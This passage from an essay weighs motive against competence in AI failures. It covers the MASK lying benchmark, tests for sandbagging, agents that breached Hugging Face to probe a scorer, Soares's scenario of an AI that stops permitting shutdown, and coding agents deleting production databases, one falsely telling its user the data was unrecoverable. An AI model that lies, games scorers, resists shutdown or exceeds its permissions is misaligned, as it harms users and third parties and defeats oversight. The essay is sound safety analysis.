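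They also considered whether strange input leaves the model unable to write good code. They thought this unlikely to be a large factor, since the public code that Codex learned from contains plenty of similar bugs. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) later gave this explanation more support. It tested four smaller code models on half-finished programs. On one set of problems, the models solved 41.1% to 54.9% at the first attempt when the unfinished code was sound, and 0.5% to 3.1% when it contained a potential bug. The researchers conjectured that the models overlook small changes in code, and that they can't work around a bug because good code rarely contains examples of this, both of which would be failures of skill.

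The comparison is imperfect, because these models had to build on the faulty code, while Codex saw faulty solutions to other problems. In the same study, the models solved 3.9% to 9.3% of the problems when they received no unfinished code, more than they solved with the buggy start. So they had some ability that they failed to use. Whether this counts as misalignment under the Codex definition depends on whether they could tell that the user wanted the bug repaired, and the scores don't show that.

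The definition may also be too broad. Suppose an agent multiplies correctly 99 times out of 100 and knows that its user wants correct answers. When it makes a mistake, it was still capable of giving the right answer and could tell that the user wanted it, so the definition classifies the mistake as misalignment. Most people would call it unreliability. To avoid this, researchers would have to require that the errors lean in some direction, as Codex's errors did. The definition has "various problems and subtleties", according to a footnote in the appendix.

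Codex had learned mainly to continue text, whereas developers now train models extensively to follow instructions. The experiment is therefore more useful as an example of how to test for a model's goal than as evidence about any current system.

### Ignorance and lying

The same idea applies to false statements, since a speaker may say something false out of ignorance or despite knowing better. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) introduce a test to separate the two. They argue that many earlier honesty tests measured accuracy instead, so a model could seem more honest just by knowing more.

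The test compares a model's statement under pressure with its belief, and its belief with the truth. The model is inaccurate if its belief differs from the truth. It lies if its statement differs from its belief and it intends its audience to believe the statement. To find the belief, the researchers ask about the fact three times in a neutral setting. For yes-or-no facts, they add two indirect questions. If the answers don't agree, they record that the model has no belief and don't count the case as a lie. Another language model extracts the claim from each answer, and a program compares the claims. When the researchers checked 150 cases by hand, their labels matched the automatic result 86.4% of the time.

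*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), which also uses MASK, lists six forms of this pressure. Some prompts describe a situation that gives the model a reason to deny a well-known fact. Others supply private facts and encourage the model to tell the user a different story. The rest ask it to confirm a falsehood it has already told, tempt it to invent statistics, ask it to continue a draft that contains falsehoods, or ask it outright to write disinformation.

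Ren and colleagues tested 30 models available by early 2025. Grok 2 lied in 63.0% of cases, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. Models also often evaded the question, so none in the main comparison was explicitly honest more than 46% of the time. Among 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). These models are now old, but the pattern is useful evidence that accuracy and honesty can vary separately.

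Part of the fall in honesty may come from the scoring. A model can't be scored as lying if it has no consistent belief, and the researchers found that larger models had consistent beliefs more often. So a small model may get a better honesty score partly because it more often lacks a consistent belief.

Ren and colleagues also removed the pressure on GPT-4o, for example by taking it out of the role it had been playing, and then asked it whether it had lied earlier. Its responses matched the benchmark's verdict in 83.6% of the clear cases. This gives some support to their method, because there is no particular reason to expect a model to withdraw an earlier answer that was wrong only through ignorance.

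MASK can therefore rule out ignorance as an explanation of many false statements. It doesn't show that the model's motive differs from its operator's, because in many of the prompts the operator wants the falsehood. For example, a company might tell its sales assistant to deny a defect. An assistant that knows about the defect and denies it is dishonest towards the customer but intent aligned with the company. Safety researchers have good reason to care about both honesty and intent alignment, but MASK tests only honesty.

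### Failing on purpose

A system can also hide its abilities by deliberately performing badly, which researchers call sandbagging. This is a problem for splitting safety from capability work, because people normally measure competence with tests. If a test score depends on the system's goals as well as its skill, a fault in its goals can look like a lack of skill.

The Codex definition suggests part of a solution. Suppose an agent finds the cheapest fare in 40% of trials. Engineers fine-tune a copy on a handful of solved examples, and the copy succeeds 90% of the time. A handful of examples is probably too few to teach the skill from scratch, so the agent likely had most of it already. If the copy instead stays near 40%, incompetence becomes more likely, although the engineers may have chosen a poor way to bring the skill out.

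Recovery after fine-tuning still doesn't prove that the agent was holding back on purpose. According to the Codex paper, Codex also had skill that it didn't use, and nothing in the experiment suggests that it was hiding anything. To test for purpose, researchers need to vary the consequences of a high score. They could tell one copy that a high score will lead to more work of the same kind, and another that it will lead developers to remove the skill. If both copies get the same problems and only the second does badly, the drop is hard to explain by a lack of skill.

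This test can fail too. An agent that suspects a trick may do equally badly in both conditions. An honest agent may read the warning as a hint that its developers would prefer a low score, and deliberately underperform to do what they want. So even proof that an agent underperformed on purpose doesn't fully show its motive.

### Two incidents from 2026

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations. Models in such evaluations are told to break into computer systems, so we can infer little about their motives from a breach unless we also know whether they believed the targets were real.

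If a model mistook an outside organisation's server for part of the exercise, it was trying to do what the evaluators wanted. The breach was then a well-meaning mistake, and the people who configured the evaluation share the blame. If the model recognised that the server belonged to an outsider and attacked anyway, the fault was in its motive or in its judgement of what the evaluators would allow. The misconfiguration explains how a model could reach a real server, but not what the model believed the server was, so it can't settle which account is right.

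Investigators could borrow MASK's method by showing the model the same evidence in a neutral setting, asking whether the server is real, and comparing its answer with what it did. They could also repeat the evaluation in a sealed copy, tell the model clearly that one of the servers belongs to an outside organisation, and see whether it leaves that server alone.

A result would be hard to interpret if the model had learned that everything in an evaluation is fictional, including statements that something is real. Like the system that treats the manager's complaint as noise, it might have good intentions, but no evidence inside the evaluation could correct its belief. Under the Codex definition, though, the model would count as misaligned for attacking a real server if a little fine-tuning could teach it to tell real servers from simulated ones, even if it had only been careless.

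The other case has more direct evidence about motive. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, reported on the attack in August and thought the agents' main motive seemed to be understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than stealing the answers.

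Lack of technical skill is a poor explanation for a successful break-in, but the agents could still have been bad at judging what OpenAI would permit, which is a different skill. Their wish to understand the scorer also fits more than one goal. They may have wanted to find out what OpenAI was asking for, a respectable aim that they pursued by an unacceptable method. Or they may have wanted a high score however they got it, which would make them more like Christiano's employee who cares only about performance reviews.

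A follow-up test could separate these goals by giving similar agents a full description of the scorer, including a flaw that lets them score well without doing the task. Agents that wanted the score should exploit the flaw, while those that wanted to know what OpenAI was asking for should do the task anyway and perhaps report the flaw. As with the tickets, the test assumes that the agents don't suspect its purpose.

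It also assumes that "the agents" wanted one thing. Wei Dai once put a similar problem to Shah and Christiano, using the example of a system in which an imitation of a well-meaning person asks questions of a superhuman machine. The imitation carelessly asks a question that sets the machine working towards something harmful. Shah first called this a failure of competence, since the imitation meant well and didn't foresee the result. When Wei Dai pointed out that the system as a whole was no longer trying to do what its user wanted, Shah replied that the whole system didn't really have a single motivation. Christiano thought that "trying" could apply to a coherent group of agents as well as to a single agent, but that it might not make sense for an incoherent group.

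The agents that attacked Hugging Face had been exchanging messages on an unauthorised board. An agent that joined because others had assured it that the attack was part of the evaluation would have been factually mistaken. Another could have known that the attack wasn't part of the evaluation and joined because it wanted the score. METR's finding about the main motive could be correct for the group and still be wrong about either agent.

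## Will competence improve without safety researchers?

The split leaves failures caused by an agent's lack of skill for capability work to fix. This makes sense only if AI companies will fix them. Christiano assumed in his 2019 map that they would, because customers pay for competence. The ample evidence available by late 2026 favours this assumption if competence means average skill, but is less clear if it means reliability or good judgement.

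### The rise in skill

METR's best-known measure of skill is the time horizon. Its researchers timed human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to AI models. If a model completes half of the tasks that take the experts an hour, its 50% time horizon is one hour. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) estimated OpenAI's o3's horizon at about 110 minutes and found that the best models' horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

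*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results of METR's November 2026 update to its evaluations. Faisal (2026), relaying a report in The Information, writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time has fallen to 3.6 months. A 40-hour week is about 22 times o3's horizon, but METR has since added much longer tasks, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.

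Companies also use competent systems to build more competent ones. METR examined Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in development, but called that number very uncertain. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, so readers have to trust METR's judgement more than METR would like. METR also warned that its index, which covers tasks that are easy to verify, may exaggerate the real improvement.

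Progress is slower on work that a program can't check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the harder tests in METR's November update. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies have made large gains in coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers that a program can check. The method is much harder to use when success is ill-defined or slow to appear, as when a scientist chooses a new line of research.

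Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks this has misled forecasters. He points to internal OpenAI data on the length of real research tasks that models complete with 80% success. From June to October 2026, that length grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. Naam blames a selection effect, because a benchmark needs tasks that a machine can judge as success or failure, and real work is messier.

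Companies have a motive to improve judgement, because an agent that could choose good research projects would be worth a great deal to them. But the lag suggests that wanting a kind of competence, and having the money to pay for it, may not be enough to get it soon.

### Why skill might spread by itself

One argument for expecting competence doesn't depend on customers. Nate Soares of MIRI thinks that as AI systems improve, their capabilities will carry over to new situations more easily than their alignment will.

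When a company trains a system on many different tasks, the system learns some of the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully from each one, because the same logic and the same world underlie them all. For example, an agent that learns to check a total before it pays an invoice has learned something that will help it book trains. Soares compares general skill to an attractor well, a low point that systems slide towards from many different starting places.

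But the well has a "free parameter", which is whatever the system is trying to achieve. Accurate thinking is as useful to an agent that wants a low storage figure as to one that wants to help the office manager. According to Soares, no comparable well draws a system's goals towards ours. He expects that a system will eventually become good enough to master fields far from its training, such as biotechnology, but that the good behaviour it learned in training will not transfer along with its skill. He calls this the "sharp left turn".

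Like Christiano, Soares points to evolution, which selected humans for reproduction without making it our aim. He adds that greater intelligence didn't change this, and that people invented condoms once they could reason about reproduction.

Soares also imagines a company that trains a system in games and simulations. The company corrects the system's tendency to convince itself that bad situations are unlikely, and teaches it to let operators switch it off. After the sharp left turn, the system still avoids wishful thinking, because wishful thinking is bad for almost any goal, but it no longer lets operators switch it off, because that is also bad for almost any goal.

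If Soares is right, safety researchers don't need to work on competence, because training for almost anything will produce it, and they should worry much more about motive. But his prediction relies heavily on one historical case. Soares mentions the obvious objections, including that natural selection was not an intelligent designer and that humans may owe their success to culture. He accepts that engineers who foresee the problem have a better chance than evolution had. He also admits that his view is inconvenient to test, because he expects little further warning before the turn happens.

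The pressure toward competence also favors only skills that serve almost any goal. Noticing that an action would hurt a stranger is useful to an agent that cares about strangers or expects to be punished, but to few others. A sufficiently clever system could work out what strangers would object to if it wanted to. The problem is with systems that are not yet that clever, which companies are already using.

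### Success half the time

A 50% horizon is a strange guide to whether anyone can depend on an agent. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains how METR arrives at it. METR ran each model about eight times on each task, and then fitted a logistic curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the time a human needs. In a convenient form, the curve is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵏ),

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and k controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also shows an 80% horizon for each model, which is the length at which the same curve predicts four successes in five.

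For o3, h is about 110 minutes. METR estimates the steepness from each model's results, but suppose for illustration that k is 1, so that doubling the length of a task halves the odds of success. The 80% horizon is then 110 / 4, or about 27 minutes, and the 99% horizon is 110 / 99, or just over one minute. A manager who checks every result and discards the failures could reasonably give this agent tasks that take a person two hours, but she should give it very short ones if nobody will check the results.

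Longer horizons require a kind of reliability. Suppose a task has 100 steps and a mistake at any step ruins it. To succeed half the time, an agent can make mistakes on at most about 0.7% of steps. For a 200-step task, the limit falls to about 0.35%. An agent that notices and repairs its mistakes can make more of them and still succeed. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in horizons primarily to greater reliability and ability to adapt to mistakes, combined with better reasoning and tool use. So companies that compete on long tasks have to make their agents more reliable at each step, as the premise implies.

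An AI agent may not do the same thing tomorrow as it did today. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures this consistency separately from accuracy. The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark, which involve web browsing and handling files, and 26 simulated airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail, changed the format of data and asked the agents how confident they were.

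They divide reliability into four parts. Consistency is doing the same thing each time. Robustness is coping with changed conditions. Predictability means that an agent's stated confidence is a good guide to its success. Safety, in their narrow sense, concerns how often the agent breaks rules and how serious the results are. To score the consistency of outcomes, they take each task's success rate p and average

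(2p − 1)²

over all tasks. An agent that succeeds 60% of the time on every task scores 0.04. An agent that always succeeds on 60% of the tasks and always fails on the rest scores 1. Both are 60% accurate, but the manager can learn which jobs to keep away from the second agent, and she can learn nothing of the sort about the first.

Overall reliability improved only a little over 24 months of releases, with moderate gains in customer service and hardly any on GAIA. Consistency stayed low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task. Most agents handled broken tools well, but many still had trouble when someone rephrased the instruction.

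Other parts did improve. Recent models broke far fewer rules, and each company's most capable models broke the fewest. Their confidence also matched their average success more closely. But on GAIA the models did not become noticeably better at telling their successes from their failures, and some of the newest were worse at it. This is a problem for Shah's hope that a well-motivated system will ask before it does anything drastic, because an agent that can estimate that it is wrong one time in ten, but can't tell which time, must either ask about everything or risk acting on a mistake.

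Someone might object that reliability needs no separate attention, because a sufficiently capable agent would always be right and therefore perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept this in the limit, but reply that current agents are far from that point and that harder benchmarks will keep them far from it. Their reply is convincing about the agents companies are deploying now, but less convincing against the premise itself, which only requires agents to become reliable before people hand over anything too important.

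The uneven progress also gives the premise some support. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that confidence and rule-following improved because companies trained for them, though outsiders can't confirm this because the companies are secretive. If so, companies can improve reliability when they try. They may have had little reason to try for consistency, because a programmer who reads an assistant's suggestions can ignore the bad ones. They have more reason to try when they sell agents that work unattended.

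The study covers only two benchmarks, uses only one set of supporting software for each, and relies on a language model to judge when an agent has broken a rule. It also does not measure whether the agents were trying to do what their users wanted.

### The "hot mess"

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked a related question about failures. When a model goes wrong, does it go wrong in the same way each time? Their work came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic. They gave a model the same task repeatedly, usually at least 30 times, and divided its error into two parts:

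error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how widely its answers scatter around their own average. The team then defined incoherence as the share of error that comes from variance:

incoherence = variance / error.

Suppose two agents estimate a train fare that is really £100. Each has two answers, which it gives equally often.

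| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | £118 or £122 | £82 or £122 |
| Average answer | £120 | £102 |
| Bias² | 400 | 4 |
| Variance | 4 | 400 |
| Error | 404 | 404 |
| Incoherence | 1% | 99% |

The agents' mistakes are equally large, but A is wrong in the same direction every time, while B's errors vary widely. If a company averages four independent answers from B, the variance falls to 100 and the error to 104. Averaging four of A's answers only reduces its error to 401. Hägele and colleagues found the same effect when they combined up to 32 answers from one model. They note that the method is often impractical for agents that act in the world, because actions can be irreversible, as when an agent deletes the office manager's leases.

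The team tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on multiple-choice questions, coding and questions about AI safety. These models were leading in summer 2025 but are now old. In every setting, incoherence rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Longer tasks are usually harder, so the team also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with more than the median amount of reasoning were more incoherent than shorter ones, but about as many were correct.

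Larger Qwen3 models made more coherent errors on easy questions and less coherent errors on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The team also trained small models from scratch to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models grew, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that they learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

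Incoherence, the share of error that comes from variance, can rise even when bias and variance both fall. If bias² falls from 400 to 100 and variance from 400 to 200, total error drops from 800 to 300, but incoherence rises from 50% to 67%. So the results describe what kind of error remains, and don't show that larger models are clumsier.

Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If so, incompetence will account for more of the danger than Christiano's argument for focusing on motive suggests. Critics thought the experiments fell far short of supporting the conclusion about future failures.

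RobertM (2026) objected in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that the measure has little to do with ordinary incoherence. A superhuman system with a tiny bias and a slightly larger variance would count as almost wholly incoherent, but could still be very dangerous. He also pointed out that bias may come from lack of ability. Agent A might want to overcharge the manager, or it might be using an old price list, and she can't tell which from its 1%. He thought the results for model size tended to contradict the paper's emphasis.

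*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions the finding about length. It suggests that for many questions, a long argument can make more answers look plausible than a short one can. Answers from longer attempts would then vary more because of the questions, whatever the model. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the finding but argues that "incoherence" lumps together failures with different causes and remedies.

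In replies under RobertM's critique, the team agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and apologised for a hasty blog post, which they softened. The revised paper now uses "error-incoherence". They defended their other claims, saying that the link between incoherence and task length was extremely robust, and that the link with model size was complex but gave no sign that scale alone would remove incoherence. They also said they would prefer the superhuman system with tiny errors to one with a consistent bias, because the first system's bad behaviour would be less likely to add up across copies or over time.

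One commenter in the same thread related the dispute to Soares's claim that capabilities generalise further than alignment. If that is true, an advanced system that fails should usually be pursuing the wrong goal with skill, so it should fail in much the same way each time. Scattered failures would then be evidence against the claim. The commenter thought a fair summary of the paper would call this "extremely weak evidence", which seems right. Another commenter noted that skilled players often randomise on purpose, as in poker, so scatter need not mean confusion. Hägele and colleagues also expect bias to dominate where developers train for the wrong thing, but in all their main experiments the right answer was clear and the training objective was, as far as they could tell, a good one.

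The finding about task length is still relevant to the premise, because companies are selling agents for longer and longer tasks, where a larger share of errors is hard to anticipate. Companies have good reason to reduce total error, whatever it consists of, but how much they will spend on this depends on who is harmed by the errors that remain.

### Who pays for a mistake?

Suppose a firm sells an agent that manages files and books travel. The agent sometimes loses customers' documents, which costs the customers £100,000 a year in total. It also sends so many requests to small travel websites that some crash, which costs their owners £100,000 a year in total. Each fault would cost £60,000 a year to prevent.

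Customers who lose documents ask for refunds or go elsewhere, so perhaps 90% of that loss comes back to the firm. The website owners never bought the agent and mostly can't tell whose agent it was. A few complain or sue, and 10% of their loss comes back. A firm that cares only about profit will prevent a fault when

s × L > c,

where L is the harm, s is the share of it that the firm ends up bearing and c is the cost of prevention. For the lost documents, 0.9 × £100,000 is £90,000, which is more than £60,000, so the firm pays. For the crashed websites, 0.1 × £100,000 is only £10,000, and it doesn't. Preventing either fault would leave people £40,000 better off overall. A court or regulator could change the second decision by making the firm bear more than 60% of the loss.

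The agent in this example may be perfectly intent aligned. It is trying to find the manager a cheap ticket and doesn't realise what its requests are doing. More competence would help, but the people who need it are not the ones paying for it.

In practice, one improvement often prevents several kinds of error. If the same £60,000 taught the agent to notice when any computer system is struggling, including the customer's own, the firm would buy the improvement for its customers, and the websites would benefit without paying. Much general skill is probably like this, which is the best reason to think that the market will protect third parties too. The errors it neglects are those that need a separate fix.

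Firms may also spend too little on preventing rare disasters, even when customers are the victims. Suppose a fault has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing £1 billion of harm. The expected harm is £1 million a year. But a firm worth £10 million can't lose more than it has, so the fault costs its owners at most £10,000 a year on average. They have little reason to spend more than that on prevention, unless an insurer or a regulator makes them.

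Measuring reliability has a similar problem, since every company can use published results whether or not it helped pay for them. Rabanser and colleagues, who work at Princeton, had support for their study from universities and philanthropic funders, and computing credits from OpenAI and Google. This is what one would expect if companies find such work useful but leave much of it to others, though one study proves little.

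Incentives improve competence most when customers can see the benefit and a program can check the result. Coding, mathematics and longer software tasks meet both conditions, and so does following a customer's own rules. Customers would also pay for good judgement, but developers don't yet know how to train it as well as they train coding, so it may come late. Consistency probably falls in between, and demand for it is likely to grow as fewer people check each result.

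It is less certain that anyone will pay for the skills that Christiano thought might reduce the risk of catastrophe. Understanding human psychology is valuable in almost any product, although it also helps an agent sell people things they don't need. Demand for cooperation with other AI systems is more doubtful, because the manager will pay for an agent that bargains well on her behalf, but perhaps not for one that gives up a small advantage to leave both sides better off. Defusing conflicts before they escalate seems the least likely to attract enough money, because much of the benefit goes to bystanders and a success may look as if nothing happened.

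## How much harm can a well-meaning system do by mistake?

Companies will probably leave some errors unfixed, especially rare ones and ones that hurt strangers. How much this matters for the split depends on how bad those errors can get. When Shah defended the split in 2018, he thought incompetence "probably leads to small problems, not big ones". *alignment is not all you need*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a similar view that people in AI safety might naturally hold. On this view, malfunctions will largely go away as AI systems become more competent, and malfunctions before then are unlikely to cause a global catastrophe "outside specific contexts".

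Christiano told Wei Dai that an aligned system could make mistakes that a philosophically sophisticated human wouldn't, and he called the worst of them "catastrophic mistakes". He counted preventing these as part of AI safety but not of alignment. He thought nobody could rule them out entirely, because a perfectly safe system would need a perfect understanding of physics and of every moral fact that might matter.

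These positions are compatible, since Shah was talking about what is likely and Christiano about what is possible. An agent could make thousands of small mistakes and no catastrophic ones if it always stopped to ask before the few actions that could do lasting damage. Avoiding catastrophe therefore depends largely on whether it can recognise those actions.

### Knowing when to ask

The rule "ask before you delete anything permanently" would have saved the office manager's leases. But nobody can write such a rule for every important decision, so an agent has to recognise most of them for itself. In a discussion of Christiano's ideas, a commenter who writes as zhukeepa defined what this would take. Let A be a person and S the system that helps A. Then S is "high-impact calibrated" if, for some small ε,

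P(S classifies an action as high-impact | A would consider it high-impact) ≥ 1 − ε.

If ε is 1%, S will miss at most one in a hundred of the actions that A would have wanted to hear about. The commenter thought that S could keep ε small in unfamiliar situations only by seeing the world much as A does, and compared S to an outside manager who replaces a company's founder. The new manager may have more business experience but quite different taste, often with disastrous results for the company. Christiano disagreed with several steps of this argument, and thought a system could generalise well in other ways.

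Wei Dai objected that what counts as irreversible depends on what we value. This objection applies even to a system that can predict every consequence of an action. His example was a negative utilitarian, someone who thinks morality is only about reducing suffering. They might want to spend everything they have on stopping the technological progress that leads to space colonisation, because more inhabited planets could mean more suffering. To them, money spent on anything else, such as office furniture, is an irreversible loss.

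Wei Dai accepted that a system with only slight doubts about its operator's values could avoid whatever any plausible theory of those values would forbid. This stops working when there are many theories. Suppose that each theory counts 5% of actions as irreversible and important, and that the theories have so little in common that we can treat their verdicts as independent. With n theories, the share of actions that the system can take without asking is

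0.95ⁿ,

which is 86% for three theories and 8% for fifty.

Real moral theories overlap much more than this, since almost all of them object to burning down the office. Alex Turner, who was then working on ways to measure side effects, also thought a system could get by without the right theory. In his method, attainable utility preservation, the system looks at a set of goals, which can even be random, and estimates how much an action would change its ability to achieve each one. If Vᵢ(a) is how well it could achieve goal i after action a, and Vᵢ(∅) is how well it could do so after doing nothing, a simple version of the penalty for a is

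(1/n) · Σᵢ |Vᵢ(a) − Vᵢ(∅)|.

Deleting the only copy of the leases changes what the agent could do for many goals, so it gets a large penalty, while renaming a folder gets a small one. Turner said he had experimental results supporting this but had not yet published them. He expected some loss from ignoring the more complicated things people value, but thought it would be mostly negligible. However, the method can only be as good as the agent's predictions. If the agent wrongly believes another copy of the leases exists, it will calculate a penalty near zero and delete them.

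Shah's answer was less formal. He thought the system only had to predict which actions a person would find crazy and get approval for those, which wouldn't take a perfect understanding of "irreversible" or "high-impact". He pointed out that most employees have a sense of what they can do on their own and what they should take to their manager. Such a system would treat carrying on as usual as safe, so it could buy the furniture without first settling the morality of space colonisation.

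Wei Dai replied that the manager is part of the problem. He asked Shah to think of a human as a badly designed AI that is full of security holes, is confused about its own values, and has passed tests only on a narrow range of inputs. A much more powerful system can't safely ask a person about just any action. It would have to break a large decision into smaller questions that the person can handle, then infer what they would have said about the whole. A system without the skill to do this might infer approval that the person would never have given.

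Shah then proposed gradually widening what the system is allowed to do. This would give people time to work out what they want, and they would approve anything with a large effect only after a lot of deliberation. The office manager might let her agent sort old drafts for a month before letting it delete any, and keep the tax records out of its reach for a year. This seems to be the best version of the safeguard, because the manager sets the limits herself and relies much less on the agent's sense of when to ask. The drawback is that a competitor who hands over everything at once will get more work done until something goes wrong, and Shah agreed that such competition would make the problem harder.

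### What coding agents have destroyed

Companies have already given coding agents the power to do irreversible things. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles bookings and payments for car rental firms. According to Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*, the agent was working in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system that developers use for testing, when it ran into a problem with its credentials and tried to solve it by itself. It used an access token that was meant for a limited purpose but gave it broad permissions at Railway, the company's cloud provider, and deleted a storage volume.

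A single command deleted the data in nine seconds, and Railway's system didn't ask for confirmation. The backups were on the same volume, so they were deleted too. The latest remaining restore point was months old. Techzine reports that PocketOS had to reconstruct records by hand and could not fully recover the data from those months. In a post described in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane said that some rental firms could not find the records of people who were arriving to collect their cars.

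It is harder to say whether to blame poor skill or disregard of instructions. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) prints the agent's reply when the company confronted it. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. It had not read Railway's documentation or checked whether other environments used the same volume. Those are failures of knowledge and care. But the agent also quoted a rule against running destructive commands unless the user explicitly requests them, and wrote that nobody had asked it to delete anything. The rule was about a different kind of command, though the agent wrote that deleting a volume was far worse than those.

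This confession is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a language model asked why it broke a rule can produce a plausible apology whether or not the apology is accurate. Most of the public details also come from Crane, who had contacted lawyers. The reports differ about the task. Business Today describes it as routine infrastructure work in which the agent misread a command to "clean up unused resources". If so, the agent was wrong to say that nobody had asked it to remove anything.

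On either account, the agent was plausibly still trying to fix what its user wanted fixed, so this looks like a well-meaning mistake. It is less innocent than losing the leases, because the agent had a rule that should have made it stop and ask.

Something similar happened in July 2025, when an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a production database belonging to Jason Lemkin, an investor who was trying it out. Lemkin said he had ordered a freeze on changes, so the more natural explanation is that the agent disregarded his order, although that doesn't establish what it was aiming at. The agent also told him, falsely, that he could not restore the data.

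Two later cases look more like plain mistakes. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reports that Claude Opus 5 destroyed a production database after mistaking it for a test one. The title quotes the agent's admission that the database was destroyed and the agent was to blame. Backups saved only part of the data, and Antipov draws a lesson about the risk of giving an agent unlimited permissions.

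In September 2026, a coding agent deleted 48,000 files because it mishandled Windows junctions, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*. A junction looks like a folder but points to another folder, so a program that empties it like an ordinary folder can delete files it was never supposed to touch. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* names the agent as Anthropic's Claude Code and treats the story as an allegation. If junctions were the cause, poor skill is a much better explanation than disregard, because an agent that mistakes a junction for an ordinary folder deletes the files in the other folder by accident.

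The ask-first safeguard can therefore fail in more than one way. The agent that mistook a production database for a test database had no reason to think it needed approval. The PocketOS agent had a relevant rule, which it could recite afterwards, but didn't apply it. A human contractor with the same access would probably have asked, so Shah's comparison with employees is too generous to these agents. A confirmation step at Railway, or a backup on another volume, would have helped regardless of the agent's knowledge or goals.

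These cases also give Shah some support. None is known to have done serious harm beyond one developer, or one company and its customers, and in at least three the victims recovered some or all of the data. We can't learn much from them about how often agents go wrong, because journalists don't write about agents that stopped to ask.

### When does incompetence matter most?

Shah has said that when he talks about alignment, he is thinking of systems at least about as capable as humans. His claim that mistakes will be small might be true only of those systems, or only of weaker ones. In 2021 Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research wrote about how the alignment problem changes as systems become more capable, and divided them into those less capable than humans, those roughly as capable, and those that are wildly superintelligent.

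He argued that anyone trying to align a wildly superintelligent system can ignore every concern about incompetence. Such a system would still lack some knowledge and sometimes make mistakes, but it would be superhumanly good at judging how likely it was to be wrong. For example, it would know how easily a malicious input could fool it and when it didn't understand something about human values, and if it also meant well, it would know when to ask.

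Shlegeris originally listed harmful side effects among the problems that enough intelligence would solve. He removed them after Turner objected that a system can know that people would hate a side effect and cause it anyway. But Turner's objection is about motive, and an intent-aligned system that knows its operator would hate a side effect has a reason to avoid it. For such systems, the original list seems right.

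Systems near the human level don't have this self-knowledge. Shlegeris thought it plausible that they couldn't tell us whether any input would make them do something we wouldn't like. The agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested were often similarly poor at telling which of their own answers were wrong. Weaker systems know even less about themselves, but people usually give them less to do. Shlegeris allowed that something pretty bad might happen if people deployed many AI systems that were extremely vulnerable to attack, and he wasn't sure whether to call that an alignment problem or a capabilities problem.

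This suggests that the most dangerous range is in the middle, where an agent is good enough for people to trust it with important things and not yet good enough to deserve it. To see how that can happen, let R be the value of everything an agent could destroy, and e the chance that it does so in a given year. The expected loss is

R × e.

Suppose each generation of agents makes mistakes half as often as the one before, and companies respond by trusting it with three times as much. The expected loss grows by half with every generation. After five generations it is 7.6 times what it was, although the agents make mistakes only 1/32 as often. It starts to fall only when reliability improves faster than trust grows. Trust can't grow forever, because eventually there is nothing left to hand over, but by then a single mistake could be very large.

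One commenter doubted that even Shlegeris's wildly superintelligent systems would be safe, because a system might become competent at something before it becomes competent at doing it safely. The commenter noted that humans are wildly better than chimpanzees at AI safety but may still not be good enough. On this view, safety depends on how a system's wisdom compares with its power, and a system that is superhuman in both can still have dangerously little wisdom for its power.

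Coding agents seem to be in the middle range already. Companies trust them with credentials for production systems, but the agents don't always check which system they are changing.

### Many copies of one mistake

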